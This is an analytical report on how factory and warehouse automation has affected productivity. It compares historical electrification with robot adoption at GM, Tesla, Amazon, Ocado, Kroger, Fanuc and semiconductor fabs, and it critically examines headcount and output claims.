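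Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dispute the long delay between electrification and productivity gains. Using census data on industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940, they compared industries that needed a lot of power with those that needed little, both near hydroelectric plants and far from them. Near the plants, the power-intensive industries were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920 their productivity had grown about 10% more than that of the low-power industries, beyond any such gap elsewhere. The power-intensive industries also used more machinery and a wider range of occupations within about ten years of getting electricity. The long delay reappeared when the researchers compared industries without accounting for geography.

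They conclude that electricity paid off slowly for the nation but quickly wherever it was cheap. If so, much of the forty years was spent waiting for power lines, and rebuilding was less of an obstacle than David believed. Damron's data partly support this, since plants within 30 km of a hydroelectric station were more likely to have electrified. But county averages combine old mills that converted with new ones that opened beside the dam. A county's fast gains could have come mostly from new factories, while the owners of old ones waited, as David said they did.

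### General Motors and the factory of the future

Roger Smith, who ran General Motors from 1981 to 1990, hoped to overtake Japanese carmakers by automating. GM started a robot company with the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc in 1982 and planned to have about 14,000 robots by 1990. Estimates of GM's capital spending over the decade range from roughly $40 billion to $90 billion, depending on the years and spending they include. These totals cover new models and ordinary tooling as well as robots, so they are a poor measure of what the automation cost.

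GM's showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant, which opened in 1985 with about 260 robots and driverless carts to deliver parts. Press reports from its early months described robots that sprayed paint on each other, smashed into car bodies or fitted the wrong parts. The line stopped for hours at a time while technicians looked for software faults. Months after opening, the plant was making 30 to 35 cars an hour, about half the 60 that GM had planned.

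GM also built a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, which Smith wanted to run without people. Naked Capitalism's *The Economist Wrecks Its Limited Credibility in Article on Dark Factories* quotes The Economist's description of the result as "shambolic", with robots that could not tell car models apart or fit bumpers, and costs far over budget. GM eventually closed it. But the Saginaw plant made axles, so the stories about bumpers and paint are almost certainly about Hamtramck.

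Even fairly reliable robots could have left Hamtramck running at half speed. Fang and colleagues' calculation about exceptions applies here too. In a made-up example, a line has 60 stations that each work 99% of the time, and any stoppage halts all the others. That line would run only about 55% of the time and make 33 cars an hour instead of a planned 60. Hamtramck was also launching several new luxury models at once, and they sold badly, so GM would have struggled to keep the line busy even if it had worked.

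Meanwhile GM owned half of a plant that took the opposite approach. In 1984 Toyota and GM reopened a factory in Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years earlier. Toyota ran it, hired mostly people who had worked there under GM, and built a small car much like one it already made in Japan. Robots welded the bodies, but people did nearly all the final assembly.

MIT's International Motor Vehicle Program compared car plants around the world in the late 1980s, adjusting for differences in the cars and in the work each plant did. Fremont needed 19 hours of labour per car, compared with 31 at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and 16 at Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. Fremont and Takaoka both had 45 assembly defects per 100 cars, and Framingham had 130. Because Framingham was an old, conventional factory, these numbers show what Toyota's management could do but provide no direct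 evidence about Hamtramck.

In the programme's wider survey, the most efficient plant had automated only 34% of its assembly steps, while the most automated plant, at 48%, needed 70% more labour to do the same work. The researchers attributed about a third of the productivity differences between plants to automation. They also found that badly organized high-tech plants tended to add about one technician or service worker for every line worker they removed, which would cancel the labour savings from the robots.

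### Tesla in the same building

Tesla bought the Fremont factory in 2010. Chief executive Elon Musk wanted to build the Model 3, Tesla's first mass-market car, in a plant much more automated than anyone else's, and he aimed to make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017. Tesla built 260 Model 3s in the third quarter of that year and about 2,400 in the fourth. It first built 5,000 in a week at the end of June 2018, six months late.

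The trouble started at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, where the automated line for assembling battery modules did not work as designed. Tesla had to rewrite much of the line's software, and workers put modules together by hand in the meantime. At Fremont, Tesla had automated the movement of parts and much of the final assembly, which other carmakers leave mostly to people. In April 2018 Musk told CBS that Tesla had torn out a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" because it did not work.

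One of the machines Tesla removed was a robot that used a camera to pick up fibreglass mats and lay them on top of battery packs. Musk told investors in May 2018 that it often failed to pick up the mat or put it in the wrong place, which stopped the line. Engineers then tested whether the mats reduced noise in the car. They could not detect a difference, so Tesla stopped using the mats and no longer needed the robot.

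In June 2018 Tesla also opened another assembly line in a large tent beside the factory, with far more manual work. This line made about a fifth of the Model 3s in the week Tesla reached its target. Two months earlier Musk had posted that excessive automation had been a mistake, "my mistake", and that "humans are underrated".

In *The Factory as a Machine*, Sobalvarro cites the Model 3 line as proof that production workers are more flexible than any machine. He gives no figures, and he had a commercial interest in the claim because he ran a company that sold safety systems for people and robots working side by side. His more specific point is that factories change all the time, and workers can adapt to a changed step almost at once, while engineers may need weeks or months to build an automated station. That gap matters most during a launch, when nearly every step is still changing.

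Tesla kept the robots that welded the Model 3's body, and it later tried to redesign its cars to suit the factory, most ambitiously in its "unboxed" process.

### What separates the cases

GM and Tesla each introduced a new car and new machines at the same time. When a part won't fit on such a line, the fault may be in the part, the fixture, the robot or the program, and engineers have to check all of them while production is held up. Fremont in 1984 had fewer unknowns because Toyota already knew how to build the car. The cotton mills had fewer still because they went on spinning and weaving much the same goods. Damron found no sign that mills changed their products when they electrified.

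Toyota generally had workers improve a job by hand before engineers automated it. Tesla's mats show why that order makes sense. A worker could easily have laid them by hand while the company checked whether the car needed them. Boothroyd's test for whether a product needs a given part might have shown that the mats were unnecessary before anyone designed a robot to lay them.

Electrification made factories more robust as it spread, because a broken motor under unit drive stopped one machine, whereas a broken shaft had stopped a whole room. GM's robots made its line more fragile, since a failure in any one of them could halt the rest of the line. Tesla's tent gave the company a second way to finish cars, much as Philips had with its separate lines at Drachten.

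Space to rebuild helps, as the new cotton mills show, but it was not enough at GM's new Hamtramck plant. The mills were installing proven motors, while GM was still finding out whether its robots worked.

There are too few cases to rank these conditions, especially as GM and Tesla lacked several at once. Both cases are also famous because they failed, whereas carmakers successfully automated body welding during the same decades and attracted much less attention. Welding suits robots because the parts are rigid and the work takes little dexterity.

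### Is a robot like an electric motor?

The comparison is a good one in several respects. An owner who put a motor on an old line shaft gained little, and a firm that puts a robot arm at a worker's bench is making the same kind of choice. In both cases, the larger gains require changes to the layout, the equipment and the skills of the people who design factories. Systems integrators, who have to learn each plant's process before automating it, are today's equivalent of David's scarce architects and electrical engineers. Owners of working plants also have the same reason to put off rebuilding that owners of steam-powered mills had.

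Electric motors made factories easier to rearrange because machines no longer had to be connected to a drive shaft. A firm could put them wherever the work required and move them later. But robot lines are often harder to change, as at Drachten, because each robot arm is tied to the fixtures and feeders around it.

Electrification also left the dexterous work to people. A loom with its own motor still had a weaver beside it to tie broken threads and notice bad cloth, so the factory could reorganize around the motors without first automating the handling of such problems. GM and Tesla tried to replace the people who did this kind of work, so their failures are better evidence about automating it than the electrification figures are.

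Factories in the 1900s often had to wait for a power line, and Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that this wait accounts for much of the delay. A firm buying a robot today already has electricity, so it avoids this wait. But a power line served every factory it reached, whereas much of the systems integration for robots has to be done separately for each plant, so its cost falls less as more firms adopt them.

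Finally, better robots might make old layouts more usable, whereas better motors could not have made a line shaft a good way to run a factory. A robot arm that can find a part lying loose in a tray, for example, does not need a tray with a pocket for each part. A firm that expects such robots within a few years may sensibly delay rebuilding, but a mill owner in 1910 had no comparable reason to wait.

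## How do warehouses built around robots work, and what have they gained?

Warehouse owners have had less reason than factory owners to wait for dexterous robots, because warehouse pickers used to spend most of the day walking, and carrying goods across a flat floor takes almost no dexterity. *Efficient order picking methods in robotic mobile fulfillment systems* (2019) puts search and travel at 70% of a picker's working time in a traditional warehouse. Robot-first warehouses use machines to carry the goods, while people stand in one place and handle them.

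### Shelves that come to the worker

The American company Kiva Systems installed its first permanent system in 2006, and Amazon bought the company in 2012. A Kiva warehouse keeps its stock on thousands of small movable shelving units. A squat wheeled robot drives under a unit, lifts it and carries it to a station at the edge of the storage area, where a worker takes out the item a laser pointer points to and puts it in a shipping carton.

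The robots can be simple because Kiva controlled their surroundings. Enright and Wurman (2011), in *Optimization and Coordinated Autonomy in Mobile Fulfillment Systems*, explain that each robot navigates partly by reading floor markers with cameras. It lifts whole shelving units and never touches the goods on them. People put goods on the shelves at one set of stations and take them off at another.

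Enright and Wurman, who worked for Kiva, wrote that removing the walking made workers two to three times as productive. This is plausible. If pickers spend 30% of their time handling goods and each pick takes as long as before, removing the walking could multiply their output by at most

$$\frac{1}{0.30} \approx 3.3.$$

A doubling would mean that pickers are busy 60% of the time, and a tripling would mean 90%. They spend the rest of their time waiting for shelves.

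In *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008), also from Kiva, gave the example of a bookseller that ships 100,000 boxes a day with two titles in each. With the automation of the time, the warehouse would need about 75 people on each of two shifts to pick, sort and pack, or 1,200 hours of work a day. With Kiva, it would need 25 people per shift and about 200 robots, or 400 hours of work a day, since each worker could fill 500 order lines an hour (a line is one product in one order). At $10 an hour, the firm would save $8,000 a day in wages. The example leaves out the cost of the robots and the work of refilling the shelves.

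The percentage saving for a whole warehouse is smaller than the saving in picking. *Efficient order picking methods in robotic mobile fulfillment systems* estimates that picking makes up about 50 to 65% of operating costs. If picking is half of the labour, doubling every picker's output cuts total labour by only a quarter.

Kiva's robots also avoid a weakness of the automated lines at General Motors and Tesla, because any robot can carry any shelving unit. When one of 200 robots breaks down, the warehouse loses about half a percent of its carrying capacity. This resembles the change from a line shaft to a separate motor on each machine. According to Wurman and colleagues, the robots can also work around pillars and across several rooms. A firm could therefore adopt a robot-first layout without putting up a new building. Wurman and colleagues also say a warehouse with 50 stations could start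 up within weeks. Most large conventional projects took 12 to 24 months.

Bringing goods to people does not require mobile robots, though. *Order allocation, rack allocation and rack sequencing for pickers* (2019) cites a simulation by Bozer and Aldarondo in which a four-aisle miniload, an older system whose machines fetch trays from racks, handled about as many orders as 50 Kiva robots. This suggests that most of the labour saving comes from the layout, while the robots make the layout cheaper to install and change.

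In 2014, Dave Clark, who then ran Amazon's warehouses, told the Los Angeles Times that the newest buildings using Kiva robots held 50% more stock because they no longer needed wide aisles for people (*Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers*). He also said the robots had cut the time to process an order from well over an hour to as little as 13 minutes.

Some of these gains came with more repetitive work for pickers. *Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout* (Del Rey, 2024) reports that pickers had walked 10 to 20 miles a day, which some hated, but that Amazon raised their hourly targets once they could stand in one place. An investigative publication found higher injury rates at the robotic sites. Amazon disputed this, and says that injuries at those sites were 8.5% lower in 2023 than at its other warehouses.

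### Grids and cases

The Norwegian company AutoStore eliminated the aisles. Its customers keep their goods in plastic bins, stacked on top of one another inside a metal frame, and robots drive on rails across the top. A robot lowers a gripper and pulls up the top bin of a stack. If the bin it needs is fifth from the top, robots must first move the four above it. The robot then lowers the bin to a worker at a port, who takes out the item. Used bins go back on top, so popular products stay near the surface without anyone planning it. The worker no longer walks or reaches for high shelves but still has to pick single items and refill the bins.

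Ocado, a British online grocer, developed a similar grid for food and sells it to other supermarkets. It has also gone further than most in automating the picking, using robotic arms on the grid to move groceries from storage bins into customers' bags. UK Investor Magazine's *Ocado delivers strong growth as technology solutions powers EBITDA surge* reports that the number of these arms rose from 92 to 265 in 2025, and that they handled almost 40% of the volume at Ocado's centre in Luton. The grid makes picking easier because the software tracks which product is in each bin, so the arms never have to search a shelf.

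Grid operators get faster at starting up new sites. Ocado Group (2018) reported that its centre in Erith, London, took three weeks to reach a throughput that its first robotic warehouse, in Andover, reached in 32 weeks. The dense structure is a drawback in an emergency. In 2019 a fire that began at a robot's charging point destroyed the Andover warehouse.

The American company Symbotic automates the warehouses that supply shops, which mostly handle whole cases of a product. Robot arms take incoming pallets apart, and small vehicles carry the cases into a dense rack with many levels. When a shop places an order, the vehicles bring the cases out in a planned sequence, and other arms stack them into a pallet for that shop with the sturdy cases at the bottom. Warehouse workers no longer drive along aisles and lift cases by hand, but people still look after the machines and deal with damaged cases.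 The robots can work with rigid, rectangular cases because shop staff open them and put the single items on the shelves. An online retailer's warehouse has to handle single items because its customers order one bottle of shampoo at a time.

### One order through Shreveport

Amazon's most automated warehouse opened in Shreveport, Louisiana, in October 2024. It has five floors and more than 3 million square feet of space, and Amazon says its main storage system, Sequoia, can hold over 30 million items.

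Before the order arrives, workers put both products into containers, which mobile robots take into Sequoia. When it arrives, the robots bring the containers to workers at picking stations, at a height between the thigh and the chest, so nobody has to climb or squat. Larger goods come on movable shelves carried by Hercules, a descendant of the Kiva robot, or by Titan, which can lift twice as much. Only authorized specialists may enter the areas where Hercules and Titan work.

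Items in the same order, such as shampoo and a book, still have to be brought together. Amazon says its Sparrow robot arm uses cameras to find individual items in containers, moves them into the right tote, and can handle more than 200 million different products. The tote then goes to workers for packing. For some orders, a machine measures the goods and makes a paper bag to fit.

Robots do most of the work from here. An arm called Robin lifts the package from a conveyor with suction cups and puts it on a small mobile robot, which carries it towards the loading dock. Another arm, Cardinal, picks the package out of a pile, reads the label and places it in a cart. Proteus, a mobile robot that can move safely among people, takes the cart to the dock.

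Packing makes the later steps easy to automate. Shampoo and a book differ in shape, weight and stiffness, but once each is in a labeled bag, a suction cup can lift either one. The work that is hard to automate comes before packing, when people put stock into containers and take single items out.

### What Amazon has gained

Amazon has published results, estimates and targets for buildings like Shreveport. Other figures come from internal documents that The New York Times described in an October 2025 report. Picciano's blog post *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* reposts that report.

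| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| Orders processed up to 25% faster | Result, according to Amazon |
| 25% better productivity | Estimate by Amazon |
| 25% better cost to serve in peak seasons | Target set by Amazon |
| A quarter fewer workers at Shreveport in 2024 than without automation | Internal calculation, in Picciano |
| About half as many workers at Shreveport in 2026 as without automation | Internal forecast from 2025, in Picciano |
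| 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer of about 4,000 workers at Stone Mountain, Georgia | Internal projection for a converted warehouse, in Picciano |

Only the first figure is a result that Amazon has published, and it measures how quickly orders move, not how much labour they take. The internal calculation for 2024 is more useful. Employing a quarter fewer people for the same output means that each produces a third more. But the comparison is with an imaginary Shreveport that has no automation, and the Times does not explain how Amazon estimated its staffing. If the forecast for 2026 proves right, output per worker will be about twice that of the imaginary warehouse. The projection for Stone Mountain, an existing warehouse, implies

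$$\frac{1.10}{0.70} \approx 1.57,$$

or up to 57% more items per worker. Its baseline is at least a real building with real staff.

According to the documents, Amazon wanted about 40 buildings to follow the Shreveport model by the end of 2027, starting with a new warehouse in Virginia Beach. The whole automation plan would cost less than $10 billion and save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027, or about 30 cents for each item that Amazon picks, packs and delivers. Amazon could then avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, and more than 600,000 by 2033, when it expected to sell twice as many products.

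Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that they seemed to reflect the view of "just one team", not the company's overall hiring strategy, and that Amazon was about to hire 250,000 people for the holidays. *Amazon's holiday hiring push includes 4,000 Louisiana jobs* (Arceneaux, 2026) reports that the company planned to hire over 300,000 in 2026. These numbers include seasonal and part-time jobs and do not conflict with the documents, which describe jobs that Amazon would otherwise have had to add as it grew. Fortune (2025) distinguishes between not creating jobs and cutting them.

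Company-wide averages don't isolate the effect of robots. VCPost (2025) repeats a widely quoted estimate that Amazon shipped 175 packages per employee a decade ago and now ships nearly 3,900. Robots cannot explain a 22-fold increase. Much of it probably came from Amazon building its own delivery network over that decade and taking over parcels that UPS and the postal service used to carry. The average number of workers per warehouse has also fallen to about 670, the lowest in 16 years, but Amazon has been opening small delivery depots, which would reduce the average even without robots.

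### The work that remains

Amazon's automated warehouses have many workers, according to reporters who have visited them. WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots* found that about 4,500 people and 6,000 robots handled around 5 million products a week at a site in Wilmington, Delaware. Workers still picked the items and packed each box by hand. Even if the 4,500 were the entire staff and worked 40 hours each, the site would handle about 28 products per hour worked, whereas Kiva's makers assumed that a picker could fill 500 order lines an hour. Most of the labour must therefore be in other jobs, such as unloading, stocking shelves, packing and loading trucks, where the original Kiva system did little to help.

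Robots sort about 80% of the packages at Wilmington, and people work at manual sorting stations when the arms reach their limit. An arm can process 150% more packages than a person, WHYY reports, partly because it runs 24 hours a day. If this figure compares a full day for the arm with one eight-hour shift for a person, the arm is slightly slower per hour but still saves labour by covering the other two shifts.

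*Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) summarizes a Business Insider visit to an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California. People there monitor the robots, clear jams, and deal with damaged or mislabelled goods. They also load the trucks, packing them tightly to save space, a task Amazon is trying to automate. The site has more than 3,000 employees, up from about 1,000 when it opened in 2023, an increase Amazon attributes to demand. New warehouses usually take time to fill up, so the growth in staff does not show how the robots affected output per worker.

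Some of these jobs pay better than picking. One former picker in Connecticut now monitors mobile robots from an office in Arizona for more than twice the pay, according to VCPost. But there are few such jobs. In 2025 the Shreveport warehouse had about 2,000 employees, and a little over 160 were robotics technicians.

The main obstacle to automating the remaining handwork is the variety of products. Church's *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout* describes a weekly meeting where Amazon's engineers watch videos of their robots failing. One robot squeezes yoghurt pouches too hard, another knocks ten bottles of shampoo off the shelf while reaching for one, and tennis balls are particularly difficult.

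Amazon's Blue Jay shows how uncertain progress can be. Unveiled in October 2025, this system of coordinated arms combined three robotic stations into one that could pick, stow and consolidate goods, and Amazon planned to use it at warehouses for same-day delivery. Greenawalt (2025) wrote in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* that it could handle about 75% of the types of items Amazon stores. If all types sold equally, it could handle both items in only about 56% of two-item orders, and workers would have to help with the rest. On 25 February 2026, Amazon added a note saying that it no longer used Blue Jay but would use the underlying technology elsewhere. It did not give a reason, so the cause may have been cost, reliability or a lack of dexterity.

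Delivery stations, where drivers collect parcels for their routes, should be easier to automate because everything in them is already in a package. Yet they remain mostly manual, for reasons that have little to do with dexterity. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes Project Tetromino, an internal Amazon plan that Business Insider uncovered. The project might use trays and conveyors from the start-up Boxbot to store parcels and release them in the order a van needs them. Business Insider reported that the first site would cost $103 million and open in 2028, and that it might process packages 2.5 times as fast as current stations. Amazon told GeekWire that the details "are inaccurate and don't reflect our current plans".

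### Kroger and the need for volume

Kroger, one of the largest American supermarket chains, tested whether this kind of warehouse could work for groceries. In 2018 it agreed to build automated centres with Ocado, and it eventually opened eight. Kroger owned the business and the customer relationships. Ocado charges retailers like Kroger to use the grids and robots, according to Hargreaves Lansdown, a British investment platform.

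In November 2025 Kroger announced that it would close three of the eight, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida. It would also use outside delivery firms more, according to Mistry's *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*. Kroger dropped plans for a centre in Charlotte but kept one planned for Phoenix, according to Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses*. Kroger expected the closures and other changes to its online business to improve profits by $400 million.

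The machines could evidently move enough groceries, but there were too few orders. UK Investor Magazine reports that Kroger's Detroit centre reached a throughput 50% above its original design. Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, told Grocery Dive that online grocery shopping had not grown as much as the industry predicted during the pandemic. He also mentioned Kroger's decision to put the centres outside cities, which lengthens the drives to customers.

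A made-up example shows why volume matters so much. Suppose that the building, the robots and Ocado's fees cost $400,000 a week, however many orders come in, and that each order also takes $5 of labour. A shop assistant who walks the aisles to fill the same order costs $20. The automated centre is cheaper only above

$$\frac{400{,}000}{20 - 5} \approx 26{,}700$$

orders a week. At 40,000 orders, each costs $15. At 16,000, each costs $30, and the firm would do better to send the assistant, even though the robots are working perfectly.

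A supermarket chain also has shops close to its customers that it has already paid for. These are like the old steam-powered mills in Paul David's account. Kroger moved many of its online orders to its stores. It is keeping the automated centres where demand is dense, according to Chain Store Age, and plans to try cheaper automation inside busy stores.

Other Ocado customers besides Kroger have cut back. AJ Bell's *Ocado backs cash flow view but shares slump after mixed half-year* reports that the Canadian grocer Sobeys decided to close one of its three Ocado centres. Quilter's *Ocado results highlight just how challenging a year it has been* (2026) adds that Kroger has delayed Phoenix by two years and that the South Korean retailer Lotte has put off its centre until 2029. An earlier online grocer, Webvan, spent several hundred million dollars on a few highly automated warehouses around 2000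 and never got its costs low enough to make money.

Ocado received cash for the closures, including $350 million from Kroger, according to Transport Topics' *Ocado Gets $350 Million From Kroger for Warehouse Closures*. It defends the technology by pointing to the centres outside Britain that stayed open, where volume grew by 27% in a year, according to Quartr's *Ocado Group (OCDO) H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). It also says it has many prospective customers in the United States, now that exclusive deals in some of its main markets have ended. The growth figure excludes the sites that failed, so it shows that the centres can attract orders in the right places, but not how often retailers will choose them. Ocado Group's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) shows that the group's revenue rose by only 1% without the closure payments, and that recurring fees from retailers fell by 3%.

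Ocado's best evidence is its own online supermarket in Britain, which it runs jointly with Marks & Spencer and supplies from similar warehouses. The supermarket's sales rose 15% in the first half of 2026, and it went from an adjusted loss of £17 million a year earlier to a profit of £12 million. By then, Ocado had been delivering groceries for more than twenty years.

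## Which factories run with few people, and what do they report?

Most factories that companies call dark still have people in them, and the owners or their suppliers report most of the gains. Machining workshops and chip plants come closest to running with nobody on the floor. Phone and car makers claim as much or more, but publish less evidence that outsiders can check.

### How to read a claim

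Reported headcounts for the Philips shaver plant at Drachten vary widely. In 2012, Markoff described 128 robot arms and several dozen workers per shift. McKinsey's *Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future* (2017) reports nine production workers and more than 14 robots for each of them, which fits 128 arms. *Lights-Out Automation*, an article in the trade magazine *Assembly*, mentions only several quality specialists at the end of the line. Philips may have cut staff between 2012 and 2017, but all three counts could also be right at once if the lower ones leave out technicians and the people who bring in parts.

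A factory may also be called unmanned when it runs without workers for only part of the day. In 1981 the Japanese company Yamazaki had an "unmanned" factory that made machine tools. According to the newspaper report *Japan builds factory with no workers*, six people worked on each of two shifts, and the machines ran without them for eight hours after midnight. The report put the staff of a conventional factory at 250 per shift, but that figure probably came from Yamazaki, which was offering to build such plants for other firms at about $20 million each.

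Other claims cover one workshop in a larger plant. At its Virginia Beach site, the chainsaw maker Stihl has a building where machines stamp, weld, rivet, paint and pack guide bars, the flat steel blades that the chain runs around. A dark workshop like this makes one part, while a dark factory would take in materials and ship finished products.

The best-documented gain in Assembly's article dates from the early 1920s, when the Milwaukee company A. O. Smith opened an automated plant for car frames. The plant needed 180 operators to make up to 10,000 frames a day, whereas 2,000 people working by hand had made 3,000. Output per worker therefore rose 37-fold, from 1.5 frames a day to about 56. Readers can check this figure because the article gives the product, both workforces and both outputs, but the 180 may leave out mechanics, and 10,000 was a peak. The plant used purpose-built machines,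 decades before industrial robots existed, and ran almost nonstop until 1958.

Few recent claims are as complete. These questions help to judge them:

1. Which building does the claim cover, and which hours?
2. Does the headcount include technicians, engineers, cleaners and people in a control room?
3. Is the comparison with the firm's own old plant, with somebody else's, or with an imaginary one?
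4. Did the product, the volume or the share of work done by suppliers change at the same time?
5. Who reports the figure, and do they sell automation?

### Fanuc's factories in Japan

Fanuc, which makes robots, machine tools and their controllers, is the usual example of a dark factory. The American trade association AMT wrote in *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021) that Fanuc had run lights-out since 2001, built about 50 robots a day and could leave production unsupervised for 30 days. *No lights, no workers* (Lam, 2025) attributes nearly the same figures to a CNN Money report about 2003. These figures are badly out of date, since 50 robots a day is about 1,500 a month and Fanuc put its capacity at 11,000 a month in 2021.

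The origin of the staffing figure is also uncertain. McKinsey wrote that one Fanuc plant had only four workers per shift. Seven years earlier, Bloomberg Businessweek had reported that "you might see four people" on a floor the size of a football field, as quoted in BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010). McKinsey may have had its own source, or its figure may have come from a visitor's impression.

*More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes a tour of one of the 20 factories at Fanuc's main site. The visitors saw rows of untended machines and one worker, who seemed to be carrying cleaning or lubricating equipment. Fanuc was hosting more than 4,000 customers that week, so it had reason to show them an impressive building. *Assembly* reports that a Fanuc factory can run lights-out for up to 600 hours (25 days), with people there to do routine maintenance and deal with problems. Most of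 the workers are in the control room, according to *Japan's Rust Belt Counting on Robonomics to Run Assembly Lines* in New Equipment Digest. "Unattended" evidently means that nobody assembles products or moves parts, though staff may still be in the building.

The level of automation differs from building to building. Fanuc's machining workshops, which cut metal parts, can run without people at night and at weekends. But in *Introduction of Factories*, Fanuc says that workers and collaborative robots work together to assemble the heavy parts of its moulding and wire-cutting machines. Fanuc had called its factories "fully automated" in its 2021 announcement.

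At Fanuc's Tsukuba machining plant, which opened in 2018, robots pick raw castings out of a bin and driverless vehicles carry the work between processes, according to the company's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*. The plant has 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. In each cell, a camera finds the part and a robot loads it into a machine tool. Kusuda (2008), in *Direct input and output system*, argues that most reports on Fanuc's unmanned production focus on the robots and overlook the material-handling system that made it possible.

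Fanuc also programs its robots to try again after a failure. Suppose a camera misses a part once in 100 attempts. If a second attempt is independent of the first, both will fail only

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

of the time, or once in 10,000. With one retry at every station, Fang and colleagues' line of 50 stations would get through 99.5% of its cycles without a failure, up from 60.5%. Real failures are often not independent, since a part covered in oil may be as hard to see the second time. But a retry costs only a few seconds, and it needs no extra dexterity.

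People still work at Fanuc's Tsukuba factory. Fanuc says that checking surfaces by eye and inspecting screws are hard to automate, and it controls the temperature partly to protect workers from heatstroke.

Fanuc's best evidence on redesign comes from its workshop for the metal cabinets that house robot controllers. Fanuc's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes four versions:

| Start | Building | Main changes | Capacity |
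|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | No. 1 | Robots cut, bend, weld and paint | Not given |
| 2011 | No. 2 | New layout, with buffers to reduce waiting; robots with cameras | Not given |
| 2016 | No. 3 | More compact equipment and more inspection | 25% above No. 2, at a similar scale |
| 2022 | No. 1, rebuilt | More cutting machines; welding combined into fewer stations | 40% above No. 3 |

The 40% gain is measured against a recent building that was already automated and made the same kind of product. Much of the gain came from finding the bottleneck. After the rebuild, the bending machines finished each cycle more than 10% faster without any extra bending equipment. This partly supports the idea that a better layout gets more out of similar robots, but Fanuc also bought cutting machines, and it reports capacity, not output per worker or per dollar. The work also took 22 years at a company that makes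 its own robots.

### Why chip plants went furthest

A chip plant, or fab, makes many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps and returns to the same kinds of machine many times. Up to 25 wafers travel together in a sealed plastic box called a front-opening unified pod. A vehicle on a ceiling track stops above a machine and uses a gripper to lower the pod onto a shelf called a load port. Pins on the shelf fit into grooves under the pod and guide it into the exact position. The machine then opens the pod, and a small arm takes out one wafer at a time.

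None of this needs much dexterity, because every pod and wafer is rigid and has a standard size. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives an ultra rare video look inside its fabs* describes a video that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, released from its Arizona plant, which shows hundreds of pods moving overhead. AnandTech's *TSMC Opens Advanced Backend Packaging Fab for AI and HPC Products* reports that one of TSMC's packaging plants, where it stacks and encloses finished chips, has more than 32 km of automated transport.

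Chipmakers had unusually strong reasons to stop people from carrying wafers. People shed skin flakes and fibres even in cleanroom suits, and a particle too small to see can ruin a chip. The pod keeps the air around the wafers cleaner than the air in the room. The pod is a small controlled environment, an example of Floridi's enveloping.

The boxes also became heavy. Around 2000, chipmakers began moving from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area and are slightly thicker. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams and a 200 mm wafer 53 grams, so 25 wafers weigh 3.2 kg instead of 1.3 kg. With the pod, the load is roughly 8 or 9 kg, and a worker would have to lift it many times per shift. Wang, Chung and Wu (2003), in *The evaluation of manual FOUP handling in 300-mm wafer fab*, found that handling the pods by hand put female operators at risk of muscle and joint injuries, and that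 special guided carts had no obvious advantage over an ordinary one.

Machines from different suppliers also had to accept the same box. In the 200 mm generation, each fab had to connect its own transport system to more than 200 machines, according to Silicon Semiconductor. Costs had risen so steeply with each wafer size that chipmakers decided to cooperate on the next size, 300 mm. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *300mm Standardization Activities* dates the Japanese group, J300, to 1994 and the international one, I300I, to 1996.

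The two groups published joint guidance in 1997. Myers (1997), then president of SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment makers, summarized it in *The I300I/J300 Joint Guidance Agreement*. According to the summary, automation was "a must" in 300 mm factories. Every machine had to have standard load ports on one side only, and that side could not require regular maintenance, so that technicians would stay out of the way of the pods. Pods, ports and vehicles from different suppliers had to work together.

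Each toolmaker then had to design the interface only once for all its customers, whereas a systems integrator in another industry may redesign a gripper and fixtures for every plant. This is probably the chip industry's most useful lesson for other factories, but it is hard to copy because wafers are nearly identical everywhere, while products such as shavers and car doors have little in common.

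The change was slow even with this much cooperation. Bonora writes in Control Design that the industry began discussing 300 mm wafers in 1994 but had no manufacturing-ready systems until 2002 to 2004. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2003 that fabs were combining manual and automated handling because fully automated transport between neighbouring machines was technically difficult.

It is also hard to tell how much fabs gained from automation. Myers expected the new generation to cut manufacturing costs by 20 to 30%, mainly because larger wafers let a machine process more chips at a time. According to the *Semiconductor Manufacturing Handbook*, automated transport also keeps machines busier and shortens production times. No fab runs 300 mm wafers both with and without automation at full scale, so nobody has a clean comparison.

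### The people left in chip plants

Fabs with automated transport still employ many people. In 2024 TSMC expected its first three plants in Arizona to create about 6,000 jobs, or an average of 2,000 per plant. Many of these workers maintain the machines. For preventive maintenance, technicians open each machine on a schedule, clean it, replace worn parts and recalibrate it.

Shim reports in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* (2026) that servicing chipmaking machines is still largely manual. More than 97% of the logistics for machine components is unsuited to robots, and the machines are awkward for robots to service. Standards from the 1990s covered how wafers reach a machine, but spare parts still arrive in packaging meant for people. SEMI concludes that the remaining problem is a lack of shared standards, not of technology. SEMI writes standards, so it may be underestimating how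 much dexterity the servicing takes.

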